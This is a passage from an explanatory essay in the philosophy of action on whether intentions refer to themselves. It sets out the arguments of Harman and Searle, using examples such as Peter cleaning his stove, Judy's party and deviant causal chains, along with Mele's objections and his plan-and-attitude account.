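# Self-referential intentions and reflective stability in planning agents

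## What would it mean for an intention to be about itself?

An intention is the state of mind of someone who has settled on doing something. Philosophers of action study intentions to learn what separates the things people do on purpose from the things that merely happen to them. They disagree about what a person intends when he intends to do something ordinary. Gilbert Harman, in "Practical Reasoning" (1976), and John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), held that every intention refers to itself, because intending to do a thing includes intending that this same intention will lead one to do it. Alfred Mele argued against them in "Are Intentions Self-Referential?" (1987).

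Mele begins his abstract, available on PhilArchive, by asking what a man intends when he intends "to clean his stove today". Suppose the man, Peter, decides at nine in the morning to clean his stove before the day is out. His intention seems to be about a stove. The suggestion that it is also about itself sounds odd and needs some explanation.

### Intending, wanting, predicting, doing

Peter could want a clean stove for weeks without intending to clean it. He might also want to spend the day reading, and weigh one desire against the other. Once he intends to clean the stove, he has stopped weighing them, at least for now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009, revised 2014) sets out the account of Michael Bratman, the main developer of the view that intentions are plans. He describes intentions as attitudes that control conduct, that people tend to keep without reconsidering,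 and that serve as starting points for reasoning about means. So Peter now has to find out whether there is any oven cleaner in the house. He also has to keep his intentions consistent with one another, though his desires can conflict. He can want to spend all afternoon at the seaside and also want to spend it scrubbing the stove, but he cannot sensibly intend both.

An intention is also more than a prediction. Peter's sister, who knows his habits, may predict that he will clean the stove, which is also what he intends to do. If the stove is still dirty at midnight, she has made a mistake about the world, whereas Peter's failure lies in what he did (assuming that he had the means and simply didn't get round to it). Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) shaped the modern subject, called Peter's kind of mistake one of performance, not of judgment. Searle calls this contrast "direction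 of fit". As a *Review of Metaphysics* notice of *Intentionality* (1984) explains, beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, meaning they are correct when they match how things are. With desires and intentions, the world has to come to match the state of mind.

Intentions still depend on beliefs. If Peter learns that the landlord has removed the stove, he can no longer intend to clean it. *Intentions and Personal Identity* (2005), a conference paper on what makes someone the same person over time, describes a man who intends to go to the theatre tomorrow evening but loses that intention when he comes to believe that he will die at dawn. Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something also requires believing that one will succeed.

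At nine o'clock Peter has not yet done anything. Donald Davidson called this condition "pure intending", and his example was someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Some philosophers who follow Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, deny that this involves a separate state of mind. They hold that to intend to clean the stove is already to be on the way to cleaning it, however little progress one has made. The current revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a case that is hard for this view. A man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. Taking the shortest route is now impossible, so he is no longer on the way to doing it, yet he still intends to. It is difficult to explain the aim of his steps without mentioning a state of mind that directs them. Most philosophers of action accept such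 a state, and the argument about self-reference assumes it, because an intention that causes an action and is mentioned in its own content has to be distinct from that action.

At nine, Peter intends to clean the oven later. At four, he is kneeling in front of it with a sponge, and his intention now concerns what he is doing at that moment. Searle called the earlier state a prior intention and the later one an intention in action. The intention in action starts the movement and guides it until the job is done. It is also far more specific, since it covers how hard to press and which way to scrub, while the prior intention would fit almost any way of cleaning. Either can occur without the other. John McDowell (2011) points out that a prior intention may never lead to an action, because something prevents the person, or he changes his mind or forgets. Peter might also see the milk boil over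 and wipe it up at once without having planned to.

### What a full statement of an intention contains

The content of an intention is what the person intends, stated in full. Everyday reports usually omit some of it. "Peter intends to clean his stove today" leaves out that he means the hob as well as the oven, and that he plans to use the spray under the sink. Nobody reporting Peter's intention would think of adding "by way of this very intention" either, but the absence of that phrase from everyday reports does not show that a full statement could omit it.

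An intention's conditions of satisfaction are what must happen for it to count as carried out. The phrase is Searle's, and Pacherie notes in *The content of intentions* (2000) that he uses it for the requirements themselves, not the things that meet them. Peter's intention has its requirement at nine, even if no event ever meets it.

The content of a mental state ordinarily matches the conditions under which it is true or satisfied. The belief that the stove is dirty is true just in case the stove is dirty. Desires are nearly as simple. If Peter merely wants the stove to be clean by tonight, his sister can satisfy that desire by cleaning it while he is out. But if he intends to clean it, she cannot carry out that intention for him, because he intends that he himself will clean it. According to *Intentions and Personal Identity*, this holds generally, because to intend to do something is to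 intend oneself to do it. The content of an intention therefore includes the person who has it, as the one who will act.

Harman and Searle had a different kind of self-reference in mind. An intention that refers to Peter refers to a man with a sponge. They thought the intention also refers to itself, which is a particular state of that man's mind.

Mele named their view the self-referentiality thesis, and the name has stuck. In his formulation, a statement of what someone intends is adequate, for any intention at all, only if it "makes essential reference to the intention whose content is being expressed". The word "any" matters because nobody disputes that some intentions refer to themselves. Peter could resolve, for example, to write down in his diary tonight every intention he has had today, including this one. The thesis is interesting only because it also covers ordinary intentions,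 such as those about stoves. The word "essential" means that a statement of Peter's intention would leave out part of what he intends if it did not mention the intention itself.

*The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of university course notes on Searle, states the thesis for a prior intention to raise one's arm. The content of the intention is that I raise my arm and that this prior intention causes me to raise it. Likewise, the content of Peter's intention is that he cleans his stove today and that this intention causes him to clean it. Searle made a parallel claim about intentions in action, except that such an intention has to cause the bodily movement, not the whole action. So as Peter scrubs, his intention in action requires that this same intention cause his arm to move.

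### Three claims about what the intention causes

The word "causes" appears in several different claims that philosophers make about intentions, and the thesis can look more obvious than it is if one slides between them. Applied to Peter, the claims are these:

- The causal claim: in the normal case, where Peter does as he intended, his intention causes him to clean the stove.
- The satisfaction claim: in every case, Peter's cleaning the stove satisfies his intention only if the intention causes the cleaning.
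- The representation claim: in intending to clean the stove, Peter represents this intention as causing him to clean it.

The causal claim describes how actions usually come about. Anscombe denied that an intention causes the action, and one source of the worry is that causes come before their effects, while an intention need not precede what one does intentionally. Defenders reply that an intention can be a sustaining cause, one that operates for as long as the action lasts. But the causal claim doesn't specify what it takes to satisfy an intention, which is a separate matter, as desires show. Peter's desire for a clean stove may well cause him to clean it, but the desire would have been satisfied just as well if his sister had cleaned it.

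The satisfaction claim makes the usual cause of an intended action a requirement for satisfying the intention. Suppose that Peter forgets his plan by ten o'clock, then absent-mindedly cleans the stove that afternoon while talking to his mother on the phone. He has cleaned his stove today, but this morning's intention played no part in it. The causal claim covers only the normal case, so it leaves open whether the cleaning satisfied the intention, while the satisfaction claim implies that it did not. The causal claim therefore does not imply the satisfaction claim. The reverse implication does hold, because if an intention is satisfied only by what it causes, then in the normal case, where Peter does as he intended, the intention must have been the cause.

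The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cases that challenge the verdict about the forgetful afternoon. If I intend to skip breakfast, and skip it because I forget about it, then according to the entry my intention was fulfilled, though not by an intentional action. The same is true if I intend to be smiling and am smiling involuntarily. Searle took the opposite view, using an example that Zaibert recounts in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*. Someone intends to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas and succeeds, but it would be wrong to say that this person performed the intentional action of weighing 160 pounds. Searle concluded that an intention has to bring about its result in a special way before the result can count as an intentional action that satisfies it. The disagreement seems to be partly about words. Peter on the telephone did what he had intended to do, but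 it would be strange to say that he carried out his intention, which he had forgotten. If satisfying an intention means carrying it out, the satisfaction claim is hard to resist. The claim also states only a necessary condition, since an intention can cause the intended result by a freak route, such as a fit of nerves. Philosophers call such routes deviant causal chains, and they gave Harman and Searle one of their motives for the thesis.

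The representation claim goes further, because it places the causal requirement in what Peter himself has in mind. If he represents this intention as the cause of his cleaning the stove, then cleaning it absent-mindedly does not match what he represented, and the satisfaction claim follows. The satisfaction claim does not imply the representation claim, since a requirement can apply to a thing without being part of what the thing represents. A signature on a cheque is Peter's only if he wrote it, but the signature spells out only his name. Perception may work the same way. Searle held that a visual experience of a cat on a mat is satisfied only if the cat's being there causes the experience, and he counted this requirement as part of the experience's content. Several critics, among them David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and McDowell, accepted the causal requirement for both seeing and intending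 but denied that it was part of the content. Pacherie reports their objection that Searle had made the content of these states too sophisticated. A small child can see a cat and reach for it, and does not seem to need thoughts about her own experiences and intentions to do either.

The self-referentiality thesis is about content, so anyone who accepts it has gone beyond the satisfaction claim. It is less clear whether they must also accept the representation claim in any demanding sense. Searle replied to his critics that a philosopher may state an intention's content using notions the agent lacks, such as "cause" and "this intention", as long as the agent represents the same thing in some other way. Pacherie accepts the distinction but thinks Searle's case would be more convincing if he described this other way.

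### Settling on a plan and carrying it out

Adopting a plan means settling on it, which is different from carrying it out. Peter adopted his plan at nine and, if nothing interferes, carries it out at four. The two events have different effects. Because he adopted the plan, Peter stopped deliberating, bought oven cleaner, turned down an invitation to lunch, and told his sister, who arranged to eat elsewhere. These effects would have occurred even if a burst pipe had kept him away from the stove until midnight.

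Effects like these are a large part of why people settle things in advance. When the moment for action comes, there may be no time to deliberate. *Intentions and Personal Identity* compares intention in this respect with memory, which saves people from having to find out again what they already knew. Bratman lists similar advantages. People who commit themselves beforehand can decide before haste or temptation distorts their judgment. Peter, for example, can better judge whether the stove needs cleaning at nine in the morning than at eight in the evening on the sofa. Committing beforehand also lets people take on projects that last for days and lets others plan around them.

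Someone deciding whether to adopt a plan must therefore predict the effects of adopting it as well as judge the planned action, because adopting the plan can have effects that the action does not. Suppose that Peter's sister will do his ironing this morning if, and only if, she can see that he is firmly settled on cleaning the stove this afternoon. By the afternoon the ironing is finished, and suppose that cleaning the stove is now more trouble than it is worth. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes David Gauthier's view that one's life can go better for having committed oneself to an action even though, when the time comes, some alternative would be better. Gauthier held that the commitment can still be rational, provided that one acts in a way that one expects to turn out better than having made no commitment at all. Others, understandably, find this hard to accept.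 If Peter foresees at nine that by four he will have no reason to clean the stove, it is not obvious that he can settle on doing so.

Before Peter makes up his mind, the evidence suggests that the stove will stay dirty, as it has for three weeks. By adopting the plan to clean it, he changes that evidence. So when he decides, he has to ask what would happen if he adopted the plan, and whether he would then go through with it. He cannot treat his earlier prediction as fixed, because it may change with his decision.

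Someone who reasons like this has a thought about his own intention and what it would cause, but that thought need not be part of what he intends. Peter may believe that he will clean his stove today only if he settles on doing it, just as he may believe that the shop has run out of sponges, and the whole content of his intention may still be to clean his stove today. The self-referentiality thesis therefore needs more support than the fact that careful planners think about their plans. It is still an open question whether the representation claim is needed, or whether the satisfaction claim would do everything Harman and Searle wanted self-reference to do. A separate question is what changes when a planner models its own adoption of plans, so that its predictions depend on the plan it adopts and its choice of plan depends on those predictions, and whether it would stand by a plan chosen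 this way after reconsidering it.

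## Why did Harman and Searle hold that every intention refers to itself?

Harman, in *Practical Reasoning*, argued from what a person must expect in order to intend anything. Searle, in *Intentionality*, argued from what it takes to satisfy an intention. Both also drew on a puzzle about people who bring about what they set out to do, but do not do it intentionally. Mele thought none of their main arguments worked.

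### Intending to do something and expecting to do it

Harman first claims that anyone who intends to do something believes that he will do it. Wanting, hoping and aiming involve no such belief. One objection is that people often intend things they are unsure of. Albert, for example, intends to be in Rome next summer but admits that he might change his mind. Harman replies that Albert's intention and belief are qualified in the same way. Loosely speaking, Albert intends to be in Rome and believes he will be there. Strictly speaking, he believes only that he will be there unless he changes his mind, and his intention is only to be there unless something gives him enough reason to change it.

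A harder case is a sniper who fires at a distant soldier, knowing that he will probably miss, and kills him. The sniper seems to have killed the soldier intentionally, and therefore to have intended to kill him, although he did not believe that he would. Harman agrees that the killing was intentional but denies that the sniper flatly intended it. If the same man hit a bull's-eye by luck at a firing range, Harman argues, he would not have hit it intentionally, however hard he was trying. Harman thinks that we describe the killing differently because there is something wrong with killing but not with hitting a target. If so, we cannot always infer what a person intended from the fact that we call the act intentional.

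Harman admits that this does not prove the claim. He assumes it from here on and suggests that his theory will support it, to the extent that the theory is plausible on other grounds. Anyone who still thinks the sniper intended to kill the soldier will therefore reject the argument at its first step.

The claim matters to Harman because it connects theoretical reasoning, which concerns what to believe, with practical reasoning, which concerns what to intend. If an intention involves a belief about the future, then a person who settles on a plan also changes his beliefs about the future, and those beliefs have to be coherent. Harman says that, other things being equal, they are more coherent the less they leave unexplained. Someone who expects to fall over in a minute should have some idea why, perhaps that somebody will pull the rug out from under him. Someone who intends to win at cards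 should likewise have some idea how, perhaps by cheating. Harman sees the old maxim that whoever wills the end wills the means as the practical version of this demand for explanation.

### Judy's party

Harman's second claim is that forming an intention is an action people take as a means to an end. In his example, Judy is going to a party and has to choose between a taxi and the subway. The taxi stand and the subway entrance are in different directions. She decides on the taxi, and supposes that she will now walk to the taxi stand because she formed this intention and would not have done so without it. Forming the intention is therefore part of how she gets to the party. Harman concedes that it sounds odd to call it her means of getting herself to take a taxi, as if she had to make an effort of will. He means only that she expects her taking the taxi to depend on her having decided to take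 it. The same is true of her earlier intention to go to the party, which gets her out of the house in time and guides her along the way.

Harman calls such an intention positive, because forming it is a means of doing what one intends. Suppose that Judy decides to stay at home. Normally, she does not think that this intention will be what keeps her there. Even if she had never considered the matter, she would have stayed at home all evening unless she formed an intention to do something else. So her staying at home results, at most, from her not intending to go out. Harman credits this point to Judith Jarvis Thomson. But if the party tempts Judy so much that she would go unless she firmly resolved to stay, then her resolution does keep her at home, and her intention is positive.

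Even in the normal case she has a reason to form the intention. Until she does, it isn't certain that she will stay at home, since she might reconsider and decide to go to the party. Once she has settled the question, she can turn to other things and make plans that depend on her being at home. Harman calls this a negative intention because it serves to prevent a contrary decision. He adds a third kind, conditional intentions, such as Judy's intention to go to the party if Harry calls. This intention helps bring about her going if Harry calls, and otherwise has no effect.

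In Harman's view all of these intentions refer to themselves, but they do not all have the same content:

| Judy's intention | Kind | What she intends about the intention itself |
|---|---|---|
| To go to the party | Positive | That because of this very intention she will go |
| To go if Harry calls | Conditional | That if Harry calls, she will go because of this very intention |
| To stay at home | Negative | That this very intention will ensure that she does not decide to do something else |

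Harman thinks that anyone who intends to do something intends that this very intention will guarantee that he does it. He is therefore not committed to the stronger claim that every intention represents itself as the cause of the intended action.

### A short argument and a longer one

Harman has a quick argument meant to cover all three kinds. Judy forms her intention as a means to an end, so she forms it intentionally. She therefore intends to have it. If this were a further intention, she would have formed that one intentionally too, which would take a third intention, and so on without end. H. A. Prichard, Wilfrid Sellars and Paul Grice had all thought that such a regress arises. Harman avoids it by holding that there is no further intention, because intending to take a taxi includes intending to have that very intention.

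On Harman's view, the sniper case does not block the step from "she forms it intentionally" to "she intends to form it". He allows exceptions only where people act despite a reason against what they do, and Judy has no reason against deciding on a taxi. The quick argument's weakness is that it covers only intentions that somebody has formed. Davidson remarks in *Intending* (1978) that a person may intend to build a squirrel house without having decided to, deliberated about it or formed an intention to do it. If he is right, the quick argument does not cover every intention.

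Harman's longer argument proceeds by stages and concentrates on positive intentions. Here it is with its premises marked, where A is the intended action:

1. Whoever intends to do A believes that he will do A. (Premise.)
2. So he can rationally form the intention only if he can rationally form that belief. (From 1.)
3. If the intention is positive, he cannot rationally believe that he will do A whether or not he intends to. (Premise. It follows from what "positive" means, since forming the intention is his means of doing A.)
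4. So he can rationally form a positive intention to do A only if he can conclude that he has this intention and that it will lead him to do A. (From 2 and 3.)
5. He must also have some idea of how it will lead him to do A. (From 4, with the premise that a rational picture of the future has explanatory coherence.)
6. To have such an idea is to have a plan for doing A, and people intend what their plans contain. (Premise.)
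7. So he intends that his intention will lead him, in such and such a way, to do A. (From 5 and 6.)
8. If the intention described in step 7 were a second one, the same reasoning would require a third, and so on without end. (From 1 to 7, applied again.)
9. So there is only one intention, and part of its content is that this very intention will lead him to do A. (From 7 and 8, with the premise that nobody has an endless series of intentions.)

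On Harman's view, step 5 holds even for an action as easy as raising an arm. In his example, Ludwig intends to raise his arm now and simply raises it. Harman says that Ludwig's intention works in "the normal simple way", and that Ludwig has to expect it to work like this. If Ludwig sees Alice holding his arm down, he can no longer coherently have the simple intention of raising it. He can intend to try, or to push Alice away and then raise his arm. Ludwig had the expectation all along, but it becomes noticeable when Alice removes his grounds for it.

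Distant plans raise the opposite worry, that the agent has too little idea of how she will succeed. Carol agrees to read a paper to some economists in St. Louis a year from now, but she has not chosen a topic, a flight or a hotel. Harman thinks she needs only a minimal plan, in which her present intention lasts, becomes more specific as the date approaches, and leads her to take whatever steps are needed. If she couldn't count on having something to say by then, she could not now intend to read the paper. Usually, then, a person who intends something expects to go on intending it, though there are odd exceptions. If Carol arranged today for somebody to take her to a lunch appointment by force, she could intend to be at the lunch without assuming she will still intend it when the time comes.

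Harman says that none of this has to be conscious, and that a child can have intentions that refer to themselves without having an adequate concept of intention.

Step 6 is the hardest to defend. The earlier steps concern only what a person must believe about his intention, and Peter could believe all of it while intending only to clean his stove. Harman agrees that his sniper, who knows his shot will alert the enemy, does not intend to alert them. So people do not intend everything they expect their actions to involve. Harman needs the intention to be a means, as cheating is for the card player, and not a mere accompaniment, which is why he spends so long on Judy and her taxi. If forming the intention is her means of getting to the taxi stand in the same sense that the taxi is her means of getting to the party, it is natural to say that she intends the intention to get her to the stand,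 just as she intends the taxi to get her to the party. But if she merely knows that people don't usually walk to taxi stands without intending to, step 6 does not follow.

The argument also shifts from what a person can rationally intend (steps 2 to 5) to what anyone with a positive intention does intend (step 7). Someone who forms an intention without any view about how it will work may be irrational, but still seems to have the intention. The regress in step 8 doesn't close this gap, because it rules out a second intention only if we already accept step 7.

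### The climber, Mabel and Betty

Harman's other argument starts from a problem that Davidson had made famous. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson held that people act intentionally when their beliefs and desires cause what they do, but he saw that this account fails when they cause it in the wrong way. He borrowed one example from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted this death and caused it, but it is doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally. Here the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent. David Armstrong had suggested that the chain must roughly match the agent's reasoning about how to get what he wants. The gunman had reasoned that a bullet would kill his victim, so the stampede does not match his reasoning.

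Davidson was more troubled by causal chains that go wrong inside the agent. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally, though his attitudes caused exactly what they gave him a reason to do. Davidson saw no help in adding that the climber's attitudes must first make him want to loosen his hold, because one could still ask how that want caused the loosening. He despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

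Harman puts the missing requirement into the content of the intention. In his example, Mabel intends to drive to Ted's house, find him and kill him. As she backs out of her driveway, Ted happens to walk past, and she runs him over without seeing him. She intended to kill Ted and has killed him, but not intentionally. Harman changes the plan to show that this isn't just because she killed him in a different way than she intended. Suppose Mabel plans to bring Ted back to her driveway and run him over there, and the same accident happens as she sets out. She kills him in the way and place she planned, but still not intentionally. What happened differs from her plan only in how her intention led to his death. Harman concludes that her plan must have covered this too, so she intended that this very intention would lead her, by a certain route, to kill Ted.

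Betty's case is closer to the climber's. She aims a gun at a man she intends to kill, but a noise startles her, her finger contracts, and the gun goes off. Her intention did not make her pull the trigger, so on Harman's account she did not do what she intended. In a second version there is no noise. Betty's intention makes her nervous, and her nervousness makes her finger contract. Her intention now leads to the shot, but not in the normal simple way, and Harman holds that part of what she intended was for it to work in the normal way.

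To support this reading, Harman compares intentions with desires and hopes. When Mabel runs Ted over by accident, she gets what she wanted and hoped for, but she does not do what she intended. Her hope was simply that she would kill Ted, and her intention must have contained something more, which the accident did not satisfy.

The comparison is good evidence that satisfying an intention takes more than satisfying a hope. It is weaker evidence that the extra requirement is part of what Mabel had in mind, since one can accept the first claim without the second. Harman's phrase "the normal simple way" also leaves Davidson's question open, because it labels the right route from an intention to a movement without explaining what makes a route the right one.

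### Searle's formulas

Searle approached the same cases with a general theory of mental states that are about something. Early in his chapter on action in *Intentionality*, he considers the simple proposal that an agent satisfies an intention just in case he performs the action it represents. The climber's case shows that this condition is not sufficient. If the climber intended to loosen his hold, his hands did just what he had in mind, but he did not carry out his intention.

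In her chapter "Action" in Barry Smith's collection *John Searle* (2003), Joëlle Proust explains that Searle made two changes to the simple proposal. He introduced intentions in action, and he made every intention refer to its own causal role. The first change covers unplanned actions, such as Peter's wiping up the milk, because Searle takes an action to be an intention in action together with the bodily movement it causes.

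Proust writes out the second change in a compact notation, where "ia" stands for an intention in action, "pi" for a prior intention and "bm" for a bodily movement:

- ia (this ia causes bm) CAUSES BM
- pi (this pi causes action) CAUSES ACTION

The brackets enclose the content of the intention, and the capitals stand for what happens in the world when the intention succeeds. Causation therefore appears twice on each line, once as something the agent represents and once as a physical event. An action consists of an intention in action and a movement, so expanding the word "action" inside the second pair of brackets gives pi (this pi causes [ia (this ia causes bm)]).

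Applied to raising an arm, and following Pacherie's statement of the conditions of satisfaction, the two contents come to this:

- Intention in action: my arm goes up as a result of this intention in action.
- Prior intention: as a result of this prior intention, an intention in action that presents my arm as going up makes my arm go up.

The word "this" refers to a different state in each line. Both intentions refer to themselves, but the intention in action also refers to a movement, while the prior intention also refers to a whole action, which includes a self-referential intention in action.

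Pacherie recounts two clinical cases that help to separate the represented causing from the physical causing. William James described a patient who had no feeling in one arm. The patient was asked to close his eyes and raise that arm while somebody secretly held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised that it hadn't moved. In Searle's terms, he had the intention in action, but the movement that would have satisfied it didn't occur. Wilder Penfield produced the reverse case by applying an electrode to a patient's motor cortex. The patient's hand moved, and he felt it move, but he reported no experience of acting. These cases support Searle's claim that an agent who acts is aware of something besides the movement. They don't show whether the agent is also aware of that thing as the movement's cause. The first patient's surprise shows that he expected his arm to go up, but he could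 have expected that without any view about the cause.

The formulas exclude the climber because no intention in action connects his thoughts to his loosening hands. Self-reference matters less here than one might expect, since on Pacherie's explanation the climber's movement is disqualified because an intention of the right kind is missing, and one could say that without saying anything about the content of such intentions. She adds that one may even doubt whether the climber had a prior intention, and in Davidson's telling he never chose to let go. In Proust's version, the climber does form the intention to loosen his hold, and forming it unnerves him. Searle's nested formula helps with that version, because the prior intention is then satisfied only if it causes the hold to loosen through an intention in action. Even so, Proust finds nothing in *Intentionality* about how the link between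 the two intentions is set up or how it lasts through a long series of steps.

### The parallel with perception

Searle thought that perception, as with the cat on the mat, and memory also refer to themselves, so he did not introduce self-reference only to deal with unlucky climbers. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* explains that intention has the same structure with the directions reversed. A visual experience has to match the world and be caused by it, whereas an intention has to cause the world to match it.

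The comparison also covers the difference between prior intentions and intentions in action. In Searle's example, as Pacherie reports it, a prior intention to raise one's arm is related to the intention in action and to the arm going up in the same way that a memory of a flower is related to the experience of seeing it and to the flower itself. Searle said that the visual experience and the intention in action "present" their objects, because each gives a direct awareness that a memory or a plan for next week lacks. In Proust's example of a trip to Brest, she only has to think of herself as going in order to intend to go there next week. To buy the ticket, she has to point a finger at a name on a screen and put a card into a machine. Each of these movements requires an intention in action that presents it in detail.

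If the parallel between perception and intention holds, self-reference belongs to every state that puts a mind in direct causal contact with the world, and to the memories and plans connected with such states. It is then more than a special device for rescuing the theory of action. But the parallel cannot give the claim about intentions more support than the claim about perception has, and critics who denied that ordinary seeing has such complicated content raised the same objection about intentions.

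### Where the two accounts differ

Harman explains a planned action with one intention, while Searle uses two. For Harman, Carol's intention to read a paper lasts for a year, becomes more detailed, and finally leads her to read it. On Searle's account, her prior intention produces new states when the time comes, called intentions in action, and these produce her movements. McDowell rejects this division in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, using the example of a woman waiting to cross a street. On Searle's theory, when the light turns green, her prior intention generates intentions in action whose objects are the movements of her limbs. McDowell finds it more natural to say that her one intention becomes an intention in action, and that its object is still to cross the street. If he is right, the nested formula describes a relation between two states where there is only one, and the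 content of an intention would have to be closer to what Harman proposed.

Proust makes a related objection about impulsive actions. On Searle's account, someone who tears up a photograph in a rage, without a prior intention, intends only a bodily movement. But she surely intends to tear the photograph, not just to move her hands. Harman's account has no such restriction, because an agent's plan can include whatever she means to bring about.

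Harman also says more about the route from the intention to the result. His account includes the means in the plan from the beginning. Searle's formula for raising an arm covers only the arm's movement, so it does not apply to the gunman and the pigs as it stands. To cover such cases, Searle adds in his later work that people intend to do one thing by means of another, such as turning on a light by moving a switch.

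The accounts differ most clearly about Judy's evening at home. Searle's formula for a prior intention requires the intention to cause the action. If Harman and Thomson are right, Judy's intention normally does not cause her to stay at home, so by Searle's formula she could spend the evening exactly as she intended and still not satisfy her intention. Searle could reply that the intention does cause her to stay, by keeping her from forming other plans. But an intention that works this way is what Harman calls a negative intention. Its content is about not deciding otherwise, which Searle's formula does not include.

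Searle's formulas do not assume that people who intend to do something believe they will do it. A critic who thinks the sniper can intend to hit his target without believing he will can therefore reject Harman's first step and still accept Searle's account. Harman's reliance on belief also creates a difficulty that he raises himself. An insomniac's prediction that he will lie awake keeps him awake, but he does not intend to stay awake. Searle can distinguish this prediction from an intention by its direction of fit. Harman treats a positive intention as a conception of the future that brings about what it represents, so he needs another way to distinguish the two.

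## Do Mele's objections succeed?

In "Are Intentions Self-Referential?", Mele argues that the main arguments for the self-referentiality thesis fail and that the thesis itself is problematic. He then sketches a different account of what intentions contain. Even if the arguments fail, the thesis might still be true. But because it covers all ordinary intentions, a single one that does not refer to itself would refute it.

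Mele's later work weakens one of Harman's premises, rejects another, and offers a different explanation of the facts from which Searle argues. This gives good reason to think that Harman and Searle have not proved the thesis, but less reason to think it false, although intentions not to do something come close to being counterexamples. Other philosophers have continued the debate, including Tomis Kapitan in "Intentions and Self-Referential Content" (1995) and Abraham Roth in "The Self-Referentiality of Intentions" (2000). Mele's *Is there a place for intention in an analysis of intentional action?* (1999) cites Kapitan's article and Harman's "Desired Desires" (1993).

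### How much must a person believe?

Harman's longer argument starts from the premise that whoever intends to do something believes that he will do it. Mele lists this among several requirements that philosophers have proposed, from stronger to weaker:

- The agent believes that he will do it, or probably will.
- The agent does not believe that he probably won't, though he may have no opinion.
- The agent gives some probability to doing it, perhaps well below a half.
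- The agent believes that there is a chance that he can do it.

Some such requirement seems necessary. Hardly anyone would say that a man who puts his chance of winning today's lottery at one in a million intends to win it, however much he wants to. But the condition that Mele himself endorses is much weaker than Harman's. He says only that nobody can intend to do something while convinced that he will not do it. (The condition matters in the toxin puzzle, the subject of Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, where someone can win a prize just for intending to drink something that will make him ill.)

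Suppose that Peter's employer may call him in to work this afternoon, and that Peter has no view about how likely this is. On Mele's condition, he can intend to clean the stove today without believing that he will. Harman's argument then does not apply, because it relies on the demand that people should be able to explain what they predict, and Peter has made no prediction.

Harman could reply, as he did about Albert's summer in Rome, that Peter strictly intends only to clean the stove unless his employer calls, and that Peter believes he will do that. This reply works for Peter but not for the sniper, who doubts his own aim, because an intention to hit the soldier unless he misses would be satisfied by missing. Harman can then only claim that the sniper does not flatly intend to hit the soldier, and someone who doesn't already accept Harman's premise has little reason to agree.

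Harman would do better to replace the premise with a weaker one. A person who thinks he has only a small chance of success usually thinks the chance depends on his intention. The sniper thinks that if he hits the soldier, it will be because he set out to. So he has some idea of how his intention might lead to the result, and plans often include steps that might fail. Harman still needs to show that this idea is part of the sniper's plan, and not just something the sniper believes about himself. He needed to show that anyway, so Mele's weaker condition damages the argument less than it first appears to.

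### Intentions that nobody formed

Mele's disagreement with Harman about how intentions begin is a more serious problem for Harman, whose short argument depends on the claim that people form their intentions as means to ends. Mele agrees that people sometimes form intentions by deciding, which on his view is a momentary mental action that forms an intention and resolves uncertainty about what to do. But he denies that every intention begins with such an action. In an example from *Springs of Action* (1992), he unlocked his office door one morning, and he both intended to unlock it and did so intentionally. He was in the habit of unlocking it and conditions were normal, so he had nothing to decide. He later added that if he had heard a fight inside, he might have paused to consider walking away, and then decided to unlock the door.

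If Mele is right, he never took any step to give himself the intention to unlock the door, so the short argument gives no reason to think that this intention refers to itself. Davidson's squirrel house example supports the same conclusion, but Mele's contrast also explains when people do form intentions, which is when they are unsettled about what to do.

Harman could restate his view in terms of having an intention instead of forming one. Mele unlocked the door because he had the intention, and presumably would not have done so without it. But he also relied on his eyesight to find the keyhole, without intending to have eyesight. Harman's argument requires the intention to be a means the agent adopts, as Judy adopts the taxi, and an intention that arises from habit does not seem to be one. Mele's objection therefore succeeds against Harman's claim to have covered every intention.

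This objection doesn't affect Searle, because his theory assumes nothing about how intentions arise. On his theory, Mele had an intention in action as he turned the key, and this intention referred to itself whether or not he had decided anything.

### A plan and an attitude towards it

Mele's own account, in its later form, divides an intention into a plan and an attitude towards the plan. The plan is the intention's content. It represents what the agent is to do, but it can't move anyone to act on its own, and people can take different attitudes towards it. Peter's sister may admire his plan for the stove, or hope that he never carries it out. Peter intends to carry it out, so he has what Mele calls an executive attitude towards it, which means that he is settled on the plan, though he could still change his mind.

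Peter's being settled explains why he acts at all, and his plan explains why he does one thing and not another. In Mele's example, a person who comes to intend to order a hamburger and fries does so, rather than ordering a salad or singing, because the plan in his intention represents a hamburger and fries. The simplest plans have one element, such as pushing a window closed, while others have many. Bob's plan for checking his bank account online, for example, includes clicking on the bank's link and then typing his ID and password into the right boxes. He keeps track of his progress, and the information that he has entered his ID helps to produce the next step.

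Mele therefore agrees with Harman and Searle that a full statement of what somebody intends may be far longer than anything people normally say, but he denies that it must mention the intention itself.

Many philosophers of action think of intentions as executive states, which represent an action and tend to cause it. Lumer, in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, argues that intentions must also represent the actions a person wants and prefers, a function that earlier philosophers emphasised more. This requirement helps with Harman's insomniac, whose prediction that he will lie awake tends to keep him awake. On Lumer's account, the prediction is not an intention because it does not represent anything he prefers. This explanation does not require intentions to refer to themselves.

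Mele's division also fits the way people describe deciding. At half past eight Peter was wondering whether to clean the stove, and at nine he decided to do what he had been wondering about. This description is exactly right if the content of his intention is a plan, because he first considered the plan and then settled on it. But if the content includes "this very intention", he cannot have been considering quite the same thing at half past eight, since the intention did not yet exist. Harman could reply that Peter was wondering whether to form an intention that would lead him to clean the stove, much as someone can think about buying a car without having a particular car in mind. This reply is consistent, but it implies that Peter was deliberating about his future state of mind, whereas he seemed to be thinking about the stove and how long it would take to clean.

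### Does the causal requirement belong in the content?

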